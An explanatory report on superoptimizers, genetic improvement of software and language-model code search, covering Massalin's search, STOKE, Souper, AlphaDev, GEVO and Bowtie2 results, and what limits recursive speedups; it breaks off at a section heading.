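An ordinary compiler applies a fixed list of rewrites, so it misses faster code that those rewrites can't produce. A superoptimizer searches for the best instruction sequence that computes a given function. Since the 1980s, superoptimizers have found short sequences that experienced programmers had missed, and developers have added some of them to GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's Visual C++. Nearly all of these sequences are only a few instructions long, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates to search. Checking that two pieces of code are equivalent also becomes much harder when they contain loops or use memory.

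### Massalin's exhaustive search

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) traces superoptimization to a 1979 paper by Fraser, but the name comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987). Massalin's program took a short machine-code routine for the Motorola 68020 processor and looked for the shortest routine with the same result. It generated every single instruction from a chosen subset of the processor's instructions, then every sequence of two, then three, and so on. It ran each candidate on a few test inputs and discarded it at the first wrong answer. Massalin then checked the survivors by hand. Because the program searched in order of length, the first correct sequence was also the shortest that the subset allowed.

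The tests made the search practical. An earlier version compared candidates with the original by converting both to logical formulas. It checked about 40 candidates a second and could search only programs of up to three instructions. Running the candidates on test inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second. Massalin chose the inputs so that most wrong programs would fail on the first or second one. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first three were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input.

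The program also skipped any sequence containing a wasteful part, such as the same copy made twice in a row, because the search would already have tried a shorter sequence with the same effect.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. Massalin had yet to see a wrong program pass, but Bansal and Aiken later found a number that did (*Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, 2006). For example, two numbers computed from random inputs are almost never equal, so a program that compares them looks the same in testing as one that always returns "not equal".

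### The sign function in four instructions

The sign function returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A C compiler of the time turned it into nine instructions. According to Massalin, programmers writing it by hand typically needed eight, with comparisons and jumps, and clever ones managed six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

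It relies on the carry, a single bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition or subtraction goes outside the range of a 32-bit number. The input x starts in d0, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots for the values in use). A second register, d1, can start with any value.

| Instruction | x = −7 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d0 to itself | d0 = −14, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
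| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 13, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The first instruction doubles x, which moves its highest bit into the carry. That bit is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, so whatever d1 held before, it now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction is needed only to set the carry to 1 unless x was zero, and the number it leaves in d0 isn't used. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive number.

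The same function takes only three instructions on Intel's 8086 processor. Cox (2008) reproduces them in *Superoptimizer* and remarks that the method works "by sheer dumb luck". The program has no built-in knowledge of signs or carry tricks, and finds the trick only because it tries everything.

### How fast the search grows

If there are m possible instructions at each position, there are mⁿ sequences of length n. With 50 variants,

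50⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ and 50¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵.

At 50,000 candidates a second, checking every sequence of 5 instructions takes less than two hours, while checking every sequence of 15 takes about 19 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the length that can be searched in a given time by fewer than two instructions.

This matters for self-improvement because a superoptimizer closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that searches until its time runs out. In that example, the gain grew in proportion to the amount of searching. But if each added instruction multiplies the search by 50, a superoptimizer that doubled its own speed could search code only log 2 / log 50, or about 0.18, of an instruction longer in the same time.

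Massalin's search still reached sequences of 12 instructions in several hours. Testing 50,000 candidates a second for five hours covers about 9 × 10⁸ of them, which is enough for length 12 only if fewer than six choices remain at each position. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reports that Massalin had to limit the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction. Skipping wasteful sequences presumably removed many more candidates.

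Bansal and Aiken allowed nearly all of the roughly 300 kinds of instruction on Intel's x86 processors, including those that use memory. Counting variants with different registers and constants, they had 5,453 possible single instructions. To reduce the number of sequences, they treated those that differed only in register names as one and dropped instructions that had a more efficient equivalent.

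| Length | All sequences | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,453 | 644 |
| 2 | 29 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 162 billion | 3.1 billion |

Bansal and Aiken stopped at sequences of three instructions, which took a couple of hours on one processor at about 500,000 sequences a second. If the number of sequences grew by the same factor again, length 4 would take about six months. *Superoptimization*, a set of University of Richmond lecture slides, also puts the practical limit of their method at about 3 instructions, compared with about 15 for Massalin's earlier one. Bansal and Aiken's system was faster and better at avoiding duplicates, but it searched a far larger instruction set.

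Memory and loops also make each candidate harder to check. An instruction that writes through a pointer could change almost any byte of memory, and Massalin's tests on such code were inconclusive. With a loop, the check has to hold for any number of repetitions. In a feasibility study, the software company Embecosm described loops as extremely difficult to superoptimize, mainly for this reason.

### Rules that a compiler can reuse

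A sequence that takes hours to find can still be useful if a compiler applies it millions of times. In 1992 Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner used the GNU superoptimizer, which also enumerates and tests sequences, to find replacements for short pieces of code that contain jumps, and used the results to improve GCC. Jumps can slow a program down because the processor starts on later instructions before the jump's direction is determined, and has to discard that work if its prediction was wrong. The tool only handled small functions that people had listed in advance. Embecosm later ran it on several processors, using 159 such functions, and found that the simplest processor needed the longest sequences.

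Denali, from 2002, generates only correct candidates. An expert writes rules about which calculations are equal, such as that multiplying by 4 is the same as shifting a number's bits two places to the left. Denali applies the rules in every combination, stores all the versions in one compact structure and picks the fastest. It can handle longer code than enumeration can, but it can't find a trick that the rules don't imply.

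Bansal and Aiken built a system that writes optimization rules automatically. It collected short sequences from compiled programs, searched for faster replacements and used a solver to prove that each replacement was equivalent to the original. It stored these pairs in a table for a peephole optimizer, which checks a few neighbouring instructions at a time and replaces them if the table has a faster version. The search ran once, in advance, so optimizing a whole program took less than two seconds. The system learned about 2,100 rules for speed, and they carried over well to new software. Training on the SPEC programs alone captured 97% of the optimizations for the Firefox browser.

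The gains depended heavily on how much code was timed. Six small loops over arrays ran between 1.7 and 10 times as fast as GCC's versions, partly because the system used vector instructions, which GCC didn't appear to use at the time. On complete SPEC programs, the speedup was 1–5% and varied between runs. Against Intel's compiler, it was less than 1%.

### STOKE's random search

Schkufza and colleagues gave up the guarantee of finding the best sequence in order to search longer ones. Their system, STOKE, starts with a sequence of up to 50 instructions and makes random changes. It may change an instruction's operation or one of its inputs, swap two instructions, or replace one entirely. Each version has a cost, which is roughly

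cost = wrong output bits on the test inputs + estimated running time.

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by d, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−0.1d), which is 37% for a rise of 10 and less than 1% for a rise of 50. Accepting some of these changes lets it move on from versions that no single change would improve. STOKE does most of its checking with tests, because the researchers could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 proofs. Only a version that passes every test goes to the solver.

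The best-known result is for a multiplication routine in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. GCC at -O3 built a 128-bit product out of four smaller multiplications. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses the processor's single instruction for the full product. This version ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than the library's hand-written assembly.

No series of short rewrites leads from GCC's version to STOKE's. A search that made only small correct changes would have to build the new method alongside the old one, slowing the program at every step, and then delete the old one. Random search is very unlikely to do that, so STOKE runs a separate search that starts from random instructions and at first selects only for correct answers.

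Counting wrong bits works only when a nearly correct answer is a step towards a correct program. One test problem was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always has exactly one bit set, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong and scores very well. STOKE failed on this problem and two similar ones when it searched from scratch, although it could still improve the original code.

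STOKE also can't optimize across the repetitions of a loop. In a test that doubled every number in a linked list, GCC kept the current position in a register throughout, while STOKE's version copied it to and from memory on every repetition and ran more slowly. The search itself takes a lot of computation. For pieces of code a few dozen instructions long, each of its two phases was allotted 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

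### Souper and the production compilers

Souper searches LLVM's intermediate form, which programs pass through between source code and machine code, so an improvement there can help every language that uses LLVM. Souper gives a solver a calculation from the program, together with known facts such as "x is less than y here". The solver first looks for a combination of instructions that gives the right answer on some input, then for any input on which that combination differs from the original. If one exists, Souper rules out the combination and tries again; otherwise, the solver has proved the two equivalent. Souper first tries a constant or an existing value, then allows one new instruction, then two.

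Many of its finds are simple facts that nobody had programmed into the compiler. In one example from Regehr's *Early Superoptimizer Results*, LLVM didn't recognize that a number multiplied by −2 can never equal 1, because the product is always even. GCC already had that optimization, and Regehr wasn't sure it was worth adding to LLVM.

Compiler developers have adopted some of the optimizations that superoptimizers found. Sasnauskas and colleagues ran Souper for up to one minute on each of 15,846 distinct calculations from the Windows kernel, and it found more efficient versions of 935. Visual C++ already had rules for many of these. The team generalized 40 of the most common ones it lacked and added them to the compiler by hand, which made the Windows kernel about 0.1% smaller and a full build of Windows 10 about 0.02% smaller. LLVM's developers also adopted some of Souper's suggestions.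 One developer listed seven changes that came directly or indirectly from Souper, but nobody measured their effect.

The team also let Souper change programs automatically. Souper runs as part of LLVM, so when they compiled LLVM and Clang with it, it was optimizing the compiler that contained it. To be safe, they allowed it only to replace calculations with constants. The new Clang was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and they couldn't explain why. On SPEC's 2006 integer programs, the overall speed score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. The changes had affected other parts of the compiler, for example by altering which functions it copied into their callers. Improving one calculation can therefore make the whole program worse, even when the new code is proved equivalent to the old.

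Building LLVM and Clang with Souper took 88 minutes the first time, compared with 13 without it. Reusing saved results cut later builds to 14 minutes. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Souper* (2022), Demir tried to repeat the experiment with newer software but could get the build to finish only once. Splitting the job into stages produced about 279,000 calculations to search, which Demir estimated would take 45 days. Souper can generate several hundred candidates for a single calculation, and each needs a solver check, so *PrediPrune* (2025) uses machine learning to discard some before the solver checks them. Souper's repository became read-only in October 2025.

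### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind tackled the same kind of problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score by trial and error. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set up the search for a sorting routine as a single-player game. Their system, AlphaDev, produced routines for sorting three, four and five items that are now in LLVM's standard C++ library. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, justine (2023), who wrote a C library, describes the work as superoptimization.

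Google DeepMind (2023) reported that the library's sorting became up to 70% faster on short sequences but only about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items. Sorting a long sequence mostly involves splitting it into smaller groups, and the short routines run only at the end. If those routines became 70% faster and the whole sort became 1.7% faster, Amdahl's law implies that the routines had taken about 4% of the total time. Even if they took no time, the whole sort would be only about 4% faster.

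The three-item routine may not be the fastest either. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) compared it with a straightforward C++ version, which compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran about 6% faster once the test's overhead was subtracted. Searching for the shortest code is convenient because length is easy to measure, but longer code can run faster, as it did in one of the comparisons of GCC and Clang.

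How much such routines speed up a program also depends on the code around them. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that merge sort was consistently faster on arrays of 10,000 to a million items when it used only the routines for six, seven and eight items. Most of the routines that accept a variable number of items brought no significant gain.

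### Why no program can always find the shortest version

So far, the computation needed to search for and check candidate programs has limited superoptimizers. Even without that limit, no superoptimizer could find the shortest equivalent of every program, because it would have to recognize every program that never halts, which is impossible.

Suppose somebody wrote such a perfect optimizer, and consider only programs that take no input and produce no output. All the ones that run forever are equivalent, since none of them does anything a user could see. The shortest of them is a single instruction that jumps to itself. A program that halts isn't equivalent to that loop, so we could find out whether a program halts by giving it to the optimizer and checking whether the one-instruction loop came out.

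Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If a checker could do this, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "halts", the program loops forever, and if it outputs "never halts", the program halts. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist, and neither can the perfect optimizer.

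The proof rules out an optimizer that always finds the shortest version of a program, but one that sometimes misses it could still halve the running time of most software. The proof also doesn't apply to code without loops, which always halts and can in principle be checked on every possible input. Massalin's search could therefore find the shortest sign function, but exponential growth in the number of candidate programs stopped it at about a dozen instructions, long before Turing's result became relevant.

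### Language models and solvers in 2026

Rewrites from a superoptimizer tend to be too specific to put into a compiler. Suppose a search finds that

((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 = (x AND 94) XOR 53,

where XOR and AND combine two numbers bit by bit. The rewrite is correct, but few programs contain those exact constants. The useful rule is that for any constants A, B and C,

((x XOR A) AND B) XOR C = (x AND B) XOR D, where D = (A AND B) XOR C.

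Developers usually work out such rules by hand, and LLVM's main collection of them has more than 50,000 lines of code. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LPG, a system that uses a language model instead. The model proposes a more general rule, then LPG checks with a solver that the rule is correct and estimates whether it is worthwhile. If the rule fails either check, the model gets the result and tries again.

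LPG generalized 90 of 102 optimizations that LLVM had missed. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, an earlier tool based on Souper and exhaustive search, generalized 35. Memorization doesn't explain the result, since LPG generalized 54 of the 62 optimizations reported after the model's training data ended. An LLVM maintainer had written that they didn't know how to generalize one of the rewrites. When the researchers posted LPG's rule, the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general. These figures count rules and don't measure speedups, which could be small given that Souper's 40 rules had only a modest effect on Windows.

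*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, November 2026) gets larger speedups by using the solver without searching for new code. It targets safety checks, which stop a program if, for example, it tries to read past the end of an array. Many of these checks can never fail. In one loop of SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any data, a counter t runs from 16 to 63 and the program reads item t − 16 of a 64-item array. LLVM can establish that t − 16 is below 48 and, separately, that the array has 64 items, but none of its analyses combines the two facts. The paper's tool, ODeSSy, gives both to a solver, which proves that the check can't fail. ODeSSy then deletes the check and leaves further optimization to LLVM.

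When a check might fail on some inputs, ODeSSy can instead add a second, faster copy of the loop that omits the check. The program tests a simple condition once before the loop starts and runs the faster copy if the condition holds.

| Program | Checks removed | Speed relative to the version with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, Julia | 56% | 3.78× |
| Base64 encoder, Swift | 26% | 1.44× |
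| SHA-256, Swift | 22% | 1.11× |
| zstd compression library, C | 25% | 1.06× |
| zlib compression library, C | 19% | 1.01× |
| CryptoSwift encryption library, Swift | 14% | 0.97× |
| LZ77 compressor, Swift | 26% | 0.83× |

Seven of the 17 programs became more than 10% faster, and the largest speedup was 4.01 times, for a compressor in Julia. All seven are small programs or single routines. The speed of the three complete libraries changed by 6%, 1% and −3%, and the 1% for zlib is within measurement noise. The speedups are measured against programs slowed by their safety checks, so they mostly recover lost speed. Removing every check from the Julia matrix multiplication would have made it 4.15 times as fast.

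The number of checks removed is a poor predictor of the speedup. In zlib, the final program had 208 fewer checks, all in code that rarely runs. In zstd it had 13 fewer, but some were in loops that run often, where a check can prevent vectorization. A few programs became slower because LLVM optimized them differently once the checks were gone. The Swift LZ77 compressor became 17% slower, and it slowed by the same amount when the researchers removed all of its checks.

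ODeSSy needs only one yes-or-no answer for each check, and half of its successful proofs take less than 8 milliseconds. A typical full compile takes about 3.5 times as long as usual with thorough settings and about 1.5 times as long with fast settings. On zlib, ODeSSy removed 62 checks in 340 seconds, while Souper removed 7 in 2,382 seconds. The comparison favours ODeSSy because Souper is designed to find general improvements, but searching for new code is slow even on a single file. On zlib's main compression file, Souper's full search ran for 2.4 hours without removing any checks, while ODeSSy removed 8 in 20 seconds.

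## What has genetic improvement of existing software delivered?

Genetic improvement (GI) has made a few programs many times faster on particular inputs, but most others became only somewhat faster or no faster. It generates many small edits to existing software, tests them, and recombines those that do well. Later superoptimizers prove that new code is equivalent to the old, which limits them to short sequences of code. GI usually requires only that new code pass a set of tests, so it can work on programs with tens of thousands of lines. Many of the largest gains come from this looser standard, because the search can remove work that isn't needed for the test inputs.

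### How the search works

Take a program that finds the largest number in a list:

```
1  best = first item in the list
2  sort the list
3  for each item x in the list:
4      stop with an error if x is not a number
5      if x > best, set best = x
6  return best
```

Line 2 is left over from an earlier version, and no later code depends on the order of the list. A GI tool, which doesn't have this information, makes random edits and runs the results.

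| Edit | Answers on the test lists | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete line 2 | Right | Much shorter |
| Delete line 4 | Right, if the test lists contain only numbers | Shorter |
| Copy line 5 below itself | Right | Slightly longer |
| Swap lines 1 and 6 | Wrong | – |

GI tools often store a variant as a list of edits to the original program. In *MAGPIE* (Blot and Petke, 2022), each edit has a type, a location and, if necessary, a piece of code to put there. That code normally comes from the same program, so the search rearranges code that programmers have already written.

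*Genetic Improvement of GPU Code*, by Liou, Forrest and Wu, describes a typical search. Their tool, GEVO, works on GPU kernels, programs that run one operation on a graphics processor. It starts with 256 copies of the kernel and makes three random edits to each. It runs the variants on all the test inputs, discards any that give wrong answers, and times the rest. GEVO keeps the best quarter unchanged and chooses parents for new variants by comparing small groups and favouring the faster ones.

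GEVO recombines two parents by pooling their edits, shuffling them and splitting them into two groups at a random point. Suppose that, in the list program, one parent deletes line 2, and the other deletes line 4 and copies line 5. One child might get both deletions, which makes it faster than either parent, while the other gets only the useless copy. Each new variant also has a 30% chance of another random edit. The cycle repeats for 48 hours.

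MAGPIE's search is simpler. It keeps one variant, adds or removes an edit at random, and accepts the result if it is no slower. After 1,000 evaluations, it stops and removes edits that contribute nothing. A 2018 survey of GI by Petke and others found that nearly all experiments published up to 2015 used evolutionary methods like GEVO's. Blot and Petke report that simple searches have since done as well, so breeding variants may matter less than the name "genetic improvement" suggests.

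### Bowtie2's seventyfold speedup

Bowtie2 is a program that finds where short pieces of DNA from a sequencing machine belong in a genome. In *Genetically Improving 50000 Lines of C++*, Langdon and Harman (2012) reported that GI produced a version that was 70 times faster on average and gave slightly better results.

The 70-fold gain applies to one kind of read. Langdon (2015), in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, explains that the search used reads from a particular scanner at the Broad Institute, 36 DNA letters long and taken from one end of a strand. The gain was measured on other reads of the same kind, which the search had not seen, so the search had not just memorized its test data. Langdon acknowledges that the search had an advantage because Bowtie2's developers had not optimized the program for such reads.

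The gain was much smaller on other data. The modified program was only 26% faster on reads of the same length taken from both ends of a strand, which came from a cancer institute's blood studies. Langdon also found it 8–30% faster than the original release on eight sets of artificial reads, 100 to 400 letters long.

It also placed fewer of these reads correctly, by between 0.2 and 2.5 percentage points. The largest drop came when Langdon applied the changes to a newer release, Bowtie2 2.2.3, and ran it on 400-letter reads taken from one end. The program ran 23% faster, but the share of reads placed correctly fell from 99.36% to 96.87%, so it failed on nearly five times as many reads.

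The search took about a day of processor time and changed only seven lines. Over the next two and a half years, Bowtie2's developers made hundreds of changes, including three of the seven. Langdon thinks they may have made those three without knowing about the GI version. They also traded speed for accuracy. On 100-letter reads from one end, version 2.2.3 was 29% slower than the original release but placed 93.5% of them correctly instead of 89.2%. The developers therefore had little reason to adopt the other four changes, which made the program faster but less accurate.

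The GI version of a related program, BarraCUDA, did go into use. BarraCUDA also matches reads to a genome, but on a graphics processor. *Genetically Improved BarraCUDA* (Langdon and Lam, 2015) reports that the program became up to three times as fast on short reads taken from both ends of a DNA fragment, and that users have been able to download the new version since March 2015. *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming* (Langdon, Lam and colleagues, 2015) reports that one critical kernel became more than 100 times as fast, but part of the credit belongs to the people who wrote some of the code that the search grafted in.

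### GEVO's gains on graphics processors

GEVO's results cover a wider range of programs. On 13 standard GPU programs, Liou and colleagues report an average improvement of 14% over fully optimized compiler output, with a maximum of 43%. A longer paper on the tool, *GEVO* (2020), reports an average of 49%, but that includes one program that improved by 412%. If the average is a plain mean, the other 12 improved by about 19% on average. Three programs showed no improvement in either paper.

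The best result in the first paper was for a kernel that trains a classifier to recognize handwritten digits. The kernel became 3.24 times as fast, which halved the total training time. On a second task, predicting people's incomes, the kernel became 2.93 times as fast, but total training time fell by only a quarter because the kernel accounted for less of the original time. Amdahl's law implies that its share was about 38%, compared with about 72% for digit recognition.

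The classifiers also became very slightly more accurate, although Liou and colleagues had picked the variants by hand from the final generation. The kernel approaches its solution step by step, and GEVO seems to have changed the stopping condition so that the kernel finishes earlier. The change also worked on data that was not used to find it. Training on a set of 8 million digits took 121 minutes instead of 1,182, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.997%.

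GEVO most often removed instructions that make threads, the parallel strands of a GPU program, wait for one another. Programmers add these to be safe. Some were unnecessary, but others could be removed only because of how that GPU schedules its threads. GEVO also deleted code that the test inputs never reached, skipped some loop iterations, and reused stored results instead of calculating new ones.

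*Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (Liou, Awan and colleagues, 2022) traced such changes in two scientific programs. One of them, ADEPT, compares DNA sequences, and its developers had published an early version and an expert's hand-tuned version. GEVO cut the early version's running time from 2,362 to 72 milliseconds, almost entirely by deleting a few lines in which every thread cleared the same memory and waited for the others. The expert had already found that problem, and GEVO's gain on the tuned version was 28% on the same processor.

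The second program, SIMCoV, simulates a coronavirus infection on a grid of lung tissue. GEVO deleted the checks that stop the program from reading beyond the edge of the grid, which sped it up by 20%. The new version passed its tests on a grid of 100 by 100 points but crashed on one of 2,500 by 2,500. Building on the failed edit, the researchers found that they could safely remove the checks, which made up 31% of the kernel's instructions, by adding a border of zeros around the grid. This kept a gain of 14%.

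### Neutral edits and edits that depend on each other

Liou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which between 20% and 40% of random edits had no observable effect on a program's behaviour, even in code that the tests exercise. Copying line 5 of the list program is one of these neutral edits. GI depends on them because a useful speedup changes the running time without changing the program's answers. But most neutral edits don't make the program faster, and the tool has to run each one to find out.

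Edits that contribute little also accumulate. GEVO's best version of the tuned ADEPT contained 1,394 edits. When Liou and colleagues removed every edit that contributed less than 1%, 17 were left, and the speedup fell only from 28.9% to 28%.

Twelve of those 17 edits worked only in combination with others. The most important combination was four edits that changed how threads exchange data. The expert had used private registers, the fastest storage on the chip, wherever possible. But GPU threads run in groups that execute the same instruction at the same time, and usually one thread in each group had to use slower shared memory. The others waited for it, so they probably gained nothing from using registers. GEVO moved all the threads to shared memory.

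Finding four such edits at once would be hopeless. The tuned program has 1,707 instructions in the form that GEVO edits. Replacing any one of them with a copy of another gives

1,707 × 1,706 ≈ 2.9 million possible edits,

and about 4 × 10¹² possible pairs. A run of about 300 generations, with 256 variants in each, produces fewer than 80,000 variants.

GEVO succeeded because it could collect the four edits one at a time. The first made every thread write its data to shared memory, and the program still gave correct answers. The second, in generation 47, made threads read some of that data back, a change that would have failed without the first. The third followed in generation 213 and the fourth in generation 221. In ten separate runs, the speedup ranged from 1.10 to 1.33 times, and the worst run missed two of the four edits.

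If the first edit had broken the program, GEVO would have discarded it and probably never found the rest. STOKE had similar trouble moving from one multiplication method to another by small correct steps. GI can find an improvement that takes several edits if the program works after each one, but it has no good way to find one where every intermediate version fails.

### What MAGPIE's percentages measure

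Editing source code is often not the best way to speed up a program. Blot and Petke used the same simple search to change four things: the settings of the compiler or Java virtual machine (the software that runs Java programs), the program's own settings, its statements, and the numbers in its code. They tested this on two solvers for logic problems (MiniSAT and Sat4j), a planner (LPG) and a machine-learning package (Weka).

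| Program | Compiler or virtual machine settings | Program settings | Statements | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSAT, with GCC | 9% | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| LPG, with GCC | 12% | 97% | 61% | 36% |
| Sat4j, on GraalVM | 25% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Weka, on Oracle's Java | 5% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the fall in processor instructions on held-out problems for the best of ten runs, compared with GCC at -O3 or the default virtual machine. If time is proportional to instructions, a fall of 25% makes a program 1.33 times as fast, a fall of 61% about 2.6 times, and LPG's 97% about 29 times. The gap between settings and source edits on LPG is therefore much wider than the difference between 97% and 61% makes it look.

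Blot and Petke counted instructions because the time for the same job varied by about 3% between runs, while the count varied by less than one part in a million. When timings vary that much, noise can easily look like a 1% gain. But fewer instructions don't always mean less time, as the comparisons of GCC and Clang showed.

The 97% came from choosing among options that LPG's developers had already written and made available to users. Blot and Petke acknowledge that their test favours changes to settings, because they took all four programs from a library for research on program settings. Even so, anyone who wants a faster program should probably try its settings before editing its code.

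Looking only at the best of ten runs also leaves out many failures. Most of the MiniSAT variants did no better than the original on unseen problems, and most of the source edits to LPG failed an earlier check on problems outside the training set. Each run trained on at most ten problems because testing was slow. With so few, a variant can easily score well by chance or by suiting those particular problems.

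Searching all four kinds of change together had mixed results. For MiniSAT with GCC, it cut instructions by 40%, compared with 25% from combining the improvements found by separate searches. But it did worse than the combined improvements in five of eight cases. For LPG with Clang, it found no improvement, even though changing the settings alone had cut instructions by 97%.

### Why the gains run out

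In MiniSAT and LPG, the best source edits were mainly deletions. A search can remove a piece of unnecessary work, such as a redundant sort or a needless wait, only once. A program with 1,000 statements also has only 1,000 possible single-statement deletions, and most of them break it.

Genetic improvement also achieves less on code that programmers have already written carefully. GEVO made the early version of ADEPT more than 30 times as fast but made the expert's version only 28% faster. In Weka, which consists of many small functions, source edits produced no improvement. Blot and Petke suggest that such concise code is hard to change safely, though they note that the search covered only part of the program.

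Specialization has a different limit, because the more narrowly GI tailors a program to particular inputs, the fewer people can use the result. A general-purpose program checks for cases that a particular user never encounters. GI can remove those checks, and it can delete more when the range of inputs is narrower. Bowtie2's 70-fold gain on one kind of read did very little for other kinds, so specializing the program for ten kinds of read would produce ten separate versions rather than one fast general one.

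The search also usually reuses code from the program itself, so it is unlikely to replace a slow method with a better one that appears nowhere in the source. Some researchers avoid this limit by transplanting code from other programs. With BarraCUDA, the search could insert new code, but people had written it by hand.

*GEVO* suggests that a longer search might have helped the programs that didn't improve. In 48 hours, the tool completed as few as 12 generations on some programs. On one that didn't improve, it spent most of its time looking for edits that passed the tests, since typically only 5–30% did. Testing was even slower for a kernel used in training neural networks, where 20 generations took seven days even after the researchers had cut each training run to about a minute.

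### Use in production

GI has a longer record of repairing programs than of speeding them up in everyday use. GenProg, the early landmark, evolved patches for C programs that failed their tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each, although a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues think that many of GenProg's design choices mattered less than its demonstration that a program could produce useful patches at all.

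*Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (Langdon, Weimer and colleagues, 2020) names two systems in live use, Janus Manager and Facebook's SapFix. Janus Manager records the inputs that cause errors during the day. At night it searches for edits to its own code that prevent them, and its developers then choose which fixes to accept. SapFix proposes repairs to Facebook's software for a developer to approve. Every genetic improvement system in use at the time required a person to accept its changes. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Callan and colleagues, 2024) describes another company's use of automated repair.

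The main obstacle in industry was often evaluating the changes. Langdon and colleagues give the example of Artemis, a GI tool that swaps a program's data structures for faster ones. A company wanted to use it on a speed-critical component, but the project had no proper performance benchmark and its tests didn't resemble real use, so the company couldn't reliably tell which changes helped. Building a benchmark would have taken a long time, and the project manager had more urgent work.

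The developers of ADEPT and SIMCoV were both impressed when Liou and colleagues showed them GEVO's edits. ADEPT's main developer thought the tool might have saved a couple of months of work. SIMCoV's developer took ideas from the edits for redesigning the algorithm. Using GI as a source of suggestions avoids much of the risk, because a programmer can see that a deleted check was necessary even if the tests pass without it.

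### Edits from language models

Language models can replace random edits with ones that resemble a programmer's. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on JCodec, a Java program for processing video. Up to 75% more edits passed the tests with the model than with the standard method of inserting existing code. But the model's edits were less varied, and the standard method produced the biggest speedup.

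A higher pass rate can be misleading, because an edit that only renames a variable passes every test but saves no time. A search that makes stranger changes fails more often but may find something valuable. In a follow-up, *Large Language Model Based Mutations in Genetic Improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) found that 77% of edits from an OpenAI model passed the tests. A model from Mistral did about as well at finding the best speedups, and simple prompts worked better than ones with more context and examples. Failures included invalid Java and refusals to answer.

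Models seem more clearly useful for recombining edits. *LLM Assisted Crossover in Genetic Improvement of Software*, from the 2025 GI workshop, reports that letting a model combine two variants gave running times 8.5% better on average than the best variant from traditional methods. The search also needed about a quarter fewer variants to make the same progress. Unlike a random shuffle, which ignores what each edit does, a model can try to keep together edits that depend on each other.

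Another approach is to test fewer poor edits. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) proposes PatchCat, a small machine-learning model that sorts edits into types, such as renaming a variable or adding error handling. The search can then discard edits of unpromising types before testing them in full.

Work from 2026 favours language models but mostly concerns small programs or formulas. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves formulas to fit data, replacing the language model's edits with random ones made the formulas less accurate. The comparison used only two datasets, with five runs on each. It started with formulas the search had generated itself, so it provides little evidence about mature software, where programmers have already made the obvious improvements. Larger systems that use language models to search for faster AI code have produced stronger results.

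### GI tools and their own code

The experiments with GEVO and MAGPIE improved other programs, not the tools themselves. GEVO couldn't have edited its own search, because it changes only GPU kernels and its search runs on a CPU. Janus Manager comes closest to self-optimization, since it repairs code in the same system as its search. But it looks for fixes to errors that users encounter, and those fixes don't improve its ability to find more.

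Speeding up a GI tool would probably help very little, because most of its time is spent compiling and testing variants. There is a small feedback effect, though, because faster variants take less time to test, so the search can try more of them before its deadline. This helps most when the program starts out very slow, as the early version of ADEPT did. The benefit ends with the run, because the next program starts at its own original speed.

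## What changes when language models search for faster code?

A language model can replace a slow method with a better one that appears nowhere in the original program. Genetic improvement rarely does this, and superoptimizers do so only for a few instructions at a time. Since 2025, systems that use a model to propose edits have made some AI programs several times faster. These systems gain much less on code that experts have already tuned, and most of the improvement comes early in a search. The model stays fixed throughout, so it gets no better at finding changes even if the code keeps getting faster.

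### What a compiler can't know

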